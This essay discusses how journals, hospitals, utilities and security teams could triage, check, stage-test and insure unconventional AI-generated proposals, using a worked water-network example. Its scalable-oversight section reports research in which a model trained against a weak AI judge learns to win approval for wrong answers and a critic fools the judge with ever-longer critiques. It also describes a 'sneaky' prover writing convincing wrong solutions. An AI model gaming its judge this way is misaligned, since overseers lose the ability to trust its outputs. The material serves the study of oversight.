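Suppose a company could finish in one year instead of four by spending an extra $5 million, with a 5% chance of causing a $20 million outage. Hurrying would cost $6 million on average. If a successful attack during the three years saved would cost $100 million, hurrying is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 6%. To justify hurrying, a company that put the chance at 1% before the warning would need to find the government's hints much more persuasive than one that put it at 5%. Some steps are worth taking at either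 figure. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists several, including making an inventory of the encryption in use and buying equipment that can run new algorithms later.

Ethereum's researchers have also suggested that large holders move their funds to fresh addresses that reveal only a hash, or scrambled fingerprint, of the public key. The public key then stays hidden until the owner spends the money, so an attacker who can calculate a private key from a public one has nothing to start from before then. Holders can take this step without knowing how the attack works.

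People have acted before on a secret that a few sceptics had checked. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. He told software makers privately, and they released repairs together while he withheld the details. Two researchers who had publicly doubted him changed their minds after he explained the flaw to them in confidence. Their endorsement was useful because they had no stake in his being right. The details leaked about two weeks after the repairs.

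The companies and agencies behind the December warning provide less of this assurance. Eight competitors are unlikely to have invented a threat together, but several sell AI or cloud services and all work with the government. None said publicly which of them had examined the evidence. A few named cryptographers without such ties could have read the findings and published their opinion of how urgent the problem was. OpenAI had arranged something similar for its withheld Yang–Mills proof, but keeping that proof secret prevented no obvious harm.

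Official advice also changes who takes the blame. Before 2 December, a security manager who caused an outage by rushing to replace encryption because of a rumour would have struggled to justify it. Afterwards, the manager could cite the NSA's advice, much as a doctor cites standard care, while a manager who did nothing would have more to explain after a break-in. The agencies therefore shifted responsibility to people who could not examine the reasons for the advice. That makes it more important for the agencies to publish those reasons eventually, so others can judge whether the warning was justified.

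### What the companies could disclose safely

How much to disclose depends on how many people use the system and how soon an attack could work. Anthropic's earlier attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, was an easy case because people did not yet depend on it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack afterwards, and the designers withdrew HAWK (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). The lattice attack was safe to publish because nobody could carry it out. But if an attack is practical and the system protects millions of people, there is a strong case for withholding the method until most of them have switched to another system.

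The companies and agencies could still disclose whether the attack needs a quantum computer, roughly how much computing it would take, and whether it affects RSA. A company that learned the attack would cost billions of dollars per key could protect its most valuable secrets first and the rest on schedule. The agencies could also set a date for publishing the details or explaining a further delay. They cannot count on secrecy lasting, since CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that thieves might steal such an attack from the AI companies.

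Naming the affected system is risky because a hostile government that knew which curve was weak could set thousands of AI agents to work on it. Even a rumour can prompt such work, as when OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes after hearing only a rumour that other famous problems had been solved. But the NSA's instructions led outsiders to suspect 256-bit curves within a day. A capable attacker can read the same instructions, so withholding the name may hide little from the attacker, while a hospital's IT department still does not know what to replace first.

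## What institutions would have to do

A journal, hospital or water company that wants to use unconventional AI proposals has seven jobs. It must choose which proposals to examine, find independent people to check them, explain the sound ones in terms others can use, test them in stages, name someone to decide, protect staff who follow the agreed procedure, and keep dangerous details from spreading too early. Institutions have long done each of these jobs somewhere, but rarely for proposals that arrive as fast as an AI can write them.

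### Deciding what gets examined

AI has made proposals much easier to write but not much easier to check. Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team looked at each report they received, which took between 30 minutes and three hours, according to Хакер's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). If each of them spent that long, one report would have taken 1.5 to 12 hours of work. *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026) recounts that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from over 15% to under 5%. The team would have spent 10 to 80 hours for each real flaw at 15%, and 30 to 240 hours at 5%.

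Some organisations have responded by refusing submissions. Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). To reduce its moderators' workload, SocArXiv, an archive for social science, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. Such refusals save time, but they also exclude good work.

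A limit on submissions is less drastic. In October 2026 arXiv began allowing each submitter only two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, which led to nearly 9,000 support requests. Under a limit, people have to choose their best work, which usually takes them less effort than it would take a moderator. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time (The Insider, 2026).

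The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns uploading. One person would need about 30 years to submit the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, but 361 employees could submit them all in a month. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

Refundable deposits would make submitters bear some of the cost of checking. Suppose someone gains $200 if a report is right and loses a $50 deposit if it is wrong. Submitting is then worthwhile only if they think the report has more than a 20% chance of being right. That would stop most careless reports, but it would also stop a proposal that has only a 2% chance of being right but would be enormously valuable to everyone else if it were. Many unconventional proposals fit this description. A better rule would return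 the deposit to anyone who had done the groundwork, such as reproducing the flaw or simulating the design, even if the proposal failed.

arXiv already penalises people who skip the groundwork. Authors face a one-year ban for "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as its scientific director put it to CERN Courier (2026). Typical evidence is a reference to a paper that does not exist. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce this on a large scale. The evidence will also become rarer as AI systems stop inventing references, whether or not their conclusions improve.

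None of these rules helps a strange proposal that reviewers read and dislike, but a partial lottery can. Since 2022 the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has asked its Fellows only whether an application for a small grant is good enough. About 60% are, and the Academy picks the winners from those at random. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Their share of applications rose by the same six points, so most of the increase seems to reflect who applied. The Academy's head says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants also accept the result more readily.

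The Academy does not yet know whether the lottery has led to better research. Its Fellows still have to assess every application, and the number of applicants has grown by about 70%. An AI could easily write thousands of applications good enough to qualify, and the grants would go to whoever entered most often. A lottery for machine proposals therefore also needs a limit on entries.

Institutions can also test a random sample of the proposals they reject to estimate how many good ones they miss, since they rarely see these mistakes otherwise. Suppose a laboratory rejects 1,000 proposals a year, tests 100 of them at random and finds two that work. Its best estimate is that it rejected about 20 good proposals, although the true number could be anywhere from two to about 70. Even with that uncertainty, the laboratory would learn more about its standard than it would from years of complaints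 by rejected applicants.

### Finding checkers the proposer did not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed this for a random group of plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59% did. With the changes, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants polluted less.

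An institution can copy this by choosing its checkers from a list and charging every proposer a standard fee. This approach works less well when the few people who can judge a proposal all hope for early access to the proposer's next model. Software from a different developer helps because it is less likely to repeat the original program's mistakes. But AI can produce far more proposals than independent experts can read, so researchers are also trying to help people with less expertise judge them.

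One method is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 people and ten technologies that few of them knew much about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the technology, so the experiment fairly imitates an expert meeting a strange but correct proposal. Judges picked the right answer 41% of the time before reading a debate and 58% afterwards. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one assigned answer whether or not it was right, did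 not improve. A weighted vote among several judges was the most accurate, rising from 46% to 65%.

The judges were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and 58% is far too low for approving a drug. People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where they judged disputed factual claims correctly 70% of the time after a debate. When Carro and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges, debate mostly didn't produce a similar gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

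Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one AI solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker AI give the verdict. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false dismissals about the same. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a right answer and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

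Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest an easy precaution. Before relying on an AI critic, a hospital or laboratory can try it on old proposals whose outcomes are known. If the critic does not catch mistakes that the staff miss, or if the staff repeat its objections without testing them, it will probably not help with new proposals either.

Debate can also be used in training. When a developer rewards a model for answers that a weaker AI judge accepts, the model gradually learns to win approval for wrong answers, a form of specification gaming. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems in this way, with and without a critic that learned to argue against each answer. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the judge became less reliable.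 With the critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap in peak accuracy.

The critic could fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also rules out objections that need more space. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a more cooperative procedure that reduces a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

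Prover–verifier training aims at answers that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it to school mathematics:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
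3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and becomes harder to fool.
4. The prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

The prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, nearly eliminated it by having one model solve the problems and training another to rewrite the solutions. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the originals, while a single model trained to do both jobs was right 22.3% of the time.

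Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The training also requires problems with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for new catalysts or cancer treatments. We don't yet know whether a model that learns to be clear about school mathematics will also be clear about these subjects.

### Paying for explanations

A rewritten solution also might not follow the reasoning that produced the original, just as the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the paper line by line. A solution that departs from that reasoning is less useful to anyone who wants to extend the original method.

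Mathematicians have a precedent for making a difficult result usable. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 authors wrote the original proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was finished, but one large part was incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to rewrite the whole proof in a form that one person could study. Their first volume appeared in 1994, and the series was still incomplete in 2023, when it had reached ten volumes.

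The people who understand a proof may retire before they have explained it. Young mathematicians have little reason to take over this work, since universities reward new theorems more than clear accounts of old ones. AI can draft explanations quickly, but the drafts may be wrong even when they read well.

Funders could therefore pay for explanations on the condition that other people can use them. To check this, they might ask readers to find a deliberate mistake in the explanation, or to apply the method to a case it doesn't cover. The grants could be small by AI companies' standards. About 2% of the estimated computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof would pay a young mathematician for a year or two.

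### Testing in stages

A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen people, then to a few hundred, then to thousands. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, reported in "Clinical Development Success Rates" (2021) that 52% of drugs passed the first stage, 29% of those passed the second and 58% of those passed the third. Of 100 drugs that enter human trials, about 85 therefore drop out before the large trials begin, when few people have taken them, and about eight reach patients.

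Stages protect people only if researchers wait for the results of each one before starting the next. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, about ten minutes apart. All six were in intensive care within a day. If the researchers had waited a few hours after the first dose, the first volunteer's reaction would have warned them in time to protect the other five.

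Regulatory sandboxes apply the same idea to businesses. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in "Inside the Regulatory Sandbox" (2020) that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering. This shows investors were impressed, but it doesn't show whether customers were better off.

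Institutions with thousands of AI proposals would run out of places to test them, because testing two new traffic rules in the same town makes it hard to tell which one caused the results. More tests also produce more false positives. If a city tries 100 useless rules and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, about five will seem to work. The city should test the rules that seemed to work again somewhere else before adopting them. It also has to keep the old method usable, and retain staff who know how to use it, so that it can go back if a new rule fails.

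### Naming who decides and recording why

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter with its reasons. For decades it kept most of these letters private. In a 2015 paper in the *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of the letters with what the companies told the public. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in 13 its press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Other companies working on similar drugs could not learn from these failures. The FDA began publishing such letters in 2025.

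Recording the reason for each rejection is especially useful for AI proposals because the tools for checking them improve so quickly. Suppose a laboratory turns down 30 catalysts because its simulation is too crude to judge them. When a better simulation appears, the laboratory can search its records for the catalysts rejected on those grounds and reopen all 30. If the records contain only the word "rejected", it would have to start again.

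Someone must also be responsible for the decision, and there must be a way to challenge it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), arXiv bans an author only after a moderator flags the paper and the section chair independently confirms the evidence, and the author can then appeal. As another safeguard, the Yang–Mills committee tried to act only on a policy it could apply to anyone. Douglas and colleagues offered to look at other people's work on the problem as well as OpenAI's, and several people sent some in, though the group could not promise to review every submission.

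Records can become empty formalities. An overworked official can ask an AI for a paragraph of plausible reasons, and the file will look better than an honest note that nobody had time to read the proposal. A useful record therefore includes something an outsider can check, such as the test the proposal failed or the evidence that would reverse the decision.

### Sharing the blame

Doctors who follow an AI's unusual advice currently risk being sued. Some American states have considered a safe harbour rule, which protects doctors who follow an approved guideline. In a 2014 paper in *Health Affairs*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues studied 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that such a rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of cases.

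A legal safe harbour for doctors who follow guidelines could be harmful for unconventional proposals, because guidelines describe what doctors already do. The law would have to protect doctors based on the process they followed rather than the treatment they chose. For example, it could protect a doctor who got an independent check, told the patient that the plan was unusual, obtained consent and watched for agreed warning signs.

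Protecting the doctor leaves an injured patient with nobody to sue. For childhood vaccines, the United States deals with this problem through a fund that pays injured people without requiring proof of negligence. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. AI developers could contribute to a similar fund in proportion to how widely their systems are used.

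Such a fund could face many claims at once, a risk that ordinary insurance mostly avoids. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $3 million. If the failures are independent, the fund pays for about one a year. If all the hospitals rely on the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the fund pays nothing in most years and $300 million in a year when the model fails. The average cost is the same, but the fund needs far larger reserves, or a rule that limits how many hospitals can depend on one model.

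### Holding back dangerous details

Software companies have a well-tested way to handle findings that criminals could use. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the developer privately and normally publishes the details after 90 days. According to its "A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics" (2022), developers fixed 93% of the 376 flaws reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. Their average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. The deadline gives developers time to act and stops them from ignoring a problem indefinitely.

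AI makes a 90-day disclosure deadline too long for keeping a flaw secret and too short for developers to repair everything reported to them. If outsiders have a 0.1% chance each day of discovering the same flaw, the chance that someone does so within 90 days is about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance becomes about 60%, which is a reason to publish and repair sooner. But AI also leaves developers with many more flaws to repair. When curl's team took July off, it asked researchers to hold their findings until August, although its founder expected attackers to keep working.

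The best solution is for whoever finds the flaws to help fix them. A company that can afford to run thousands of agents to find vulnerabilities can usually afford to send tested repairs along with its reports. A deadline for publishing makes less sense when no repair is possible. If an AI found an easy way to make a dangerous virus, publishing it after 90 days would do much more harm than good.

### A strange rule for a water network

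An invented example shows how the seven jobs fit together. An AI studies the water network of a city of 400,000 people and recommends letting the hilltop tanks drain to 30% every night. The city's engineers have always filled the tanks overnight, while electricity is cheap. The AI argues that pipes leak most at night, when people use little water and the pressure is highest, and that lower tanks would reduce the pressure. It predicts 12% less leakage and a saving of $1.6 million a year.

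The city receives 200 AI proposals a year, and its engineers can examine 20. After quickly removing incomplete ones, they choose 16 themselves and draw four by lot. The half-empty tanks proposal is one of the four. The engineers would never have chosen it, because half-empty tanks look like negligence. After a day's work, an engineer is convinced that the argument about pressure makes sense.

The state regulator then assigns a consultant at random and pays her $60,000 from a fund that all the state's water companies support. She runs the rule in another developer's simulator and asks a different company's AI for the strongest objection to it. The objection is that the original analysis assumed every pump would work. She tests this and finds that if the largest pump failed at dawn, the tanks would last three hours, while repairs usually take four. The city raises the minimum tank level to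 45%, which is enough for four and a half hours. This keeps the odd part of the proposal, which a nervous engineer might have removed by raising the minimum to 80%.

Two engineers write an explanation for the control room and ask ten operators what they would do in various emergencies. Four operators would keep draining the tanks during a large fire, so the engineers rewrite the instructions. The explanation also makes the operators less likely to decide the rule is wrong and quietly refill the tanks.

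A district of 20,000 people with its own tank follows the new rule for eight weeks while a similar district keeps the old one. If pressure drops too far, the pumps return to the old rule automatically. The nightly difference in leakage between the districts typically varies by ten percentage points, so comparing 56 nights before the trial with 56 nights during it measures the change to within about four points. Leakage falls by 9%, and the same reduction across the whole city would save about $1.2 million a year. The city extends the rule to more districts over the next few months.

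The chief engineer makes the final decision and signs a record of her reasons. In it she commits to suspending the rule if low-pressure alarms go off more than twice in a month. An insurance fund compensates residents if the rule fails, and the law protects her because she followed the procedure. Without that protection she might well have refused, since nobody would have blamed her for keeping the tanks full.

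The consultant also discovered that an attacker could empty the tanks through a flaw in the control software, which 60 other cities use. The city tells the developer privately, gives it 90 days to fix the flaw, and publishes the new operating rule without the locations of the critical pumps.

| Step | Proposals that reach it | Cost of each | Total | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
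| Quick reading | 200 | $100 | $20,000 | Engineers wasting time |
| Choice, draw and examination | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 | False dismissal because a proposal looks odd |
| Independent check | 5 | $60,000 | $300,000 | False acceptance of a faulty analysis |
| Explanation | 2 | $30,000 | $60,000 | Staff misusing the rule or quietly ignoring it |
| Staged trial | 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | False acceptance of something that works only in simulation |
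| Signed decision | 2 | $5,000 | $10,000 | False dismissal without a reason |
| Insurance | 1 | $40,000 a year | Paid from savings | False dismissal out of fear |
| Private disclosure | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Attacks on this city and 60 others |

The year's work costs $930,000, most of it spent on proposals the city does not adopt. The one it adopts saves $1.16 million a year after insurance, which covers the year's cost in under ten months. If the savings last five years, they will pay for about six years of searching. Trying all 200 proposals in a district would have cost $50 million.

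### Delay, capture and checks that become a formality

The city spent eight months checking a rule that worked, and lost about $770,000 in savings by waiting. But four of the five proposals that reached the consultant turned out to be wrong, and the city did not know in advance which four. If one of them had a 3% chance of contaminating the water supply, at a cost of $30 million, the expected loss from adopting it would have been $900,000, which is more than the city lost by waiting. Eight months of checks would be foolish for a proposal that could at worst waste a week.

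AI companies could also capture the process by paying for it, supplying its tools and deciding who sees results first. Random assignment and a common fund reduce the influence of money, as they did in Gujarat. But they don't help much if only two or three companies make AI systems good enough to check each other's work, because those companies all benefit when institutions trust AI. The consultant's ordinary water simulator was valuable partly because no AI company had made it. Institutions that give up such tools and the staff who understand them will find it hard to get them back.

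The most likely failure is that people go through all seven steps without paying attention. For *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues surveyed 25 employees who used an AI search tool that gave a source for each answer. Thirteen said they rarely or never clicked on the sources. The sample is tiny and the questions were about routine personnel matters, but a reviewer who has approved 50 sound proposals in a row may likewise approve the next one without checking it.

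Airport software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage so that supervisors can see how many the screeners catch. An institution could test its reviewers the same way, by planting faulty proposals among real ones. If the reviewers caught 30 out of 40, it would know that they detect roughly 60% to 90% of such faults, and it could retrain them if that rate was too low. It would also have to plant strange proposals that are known to work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.
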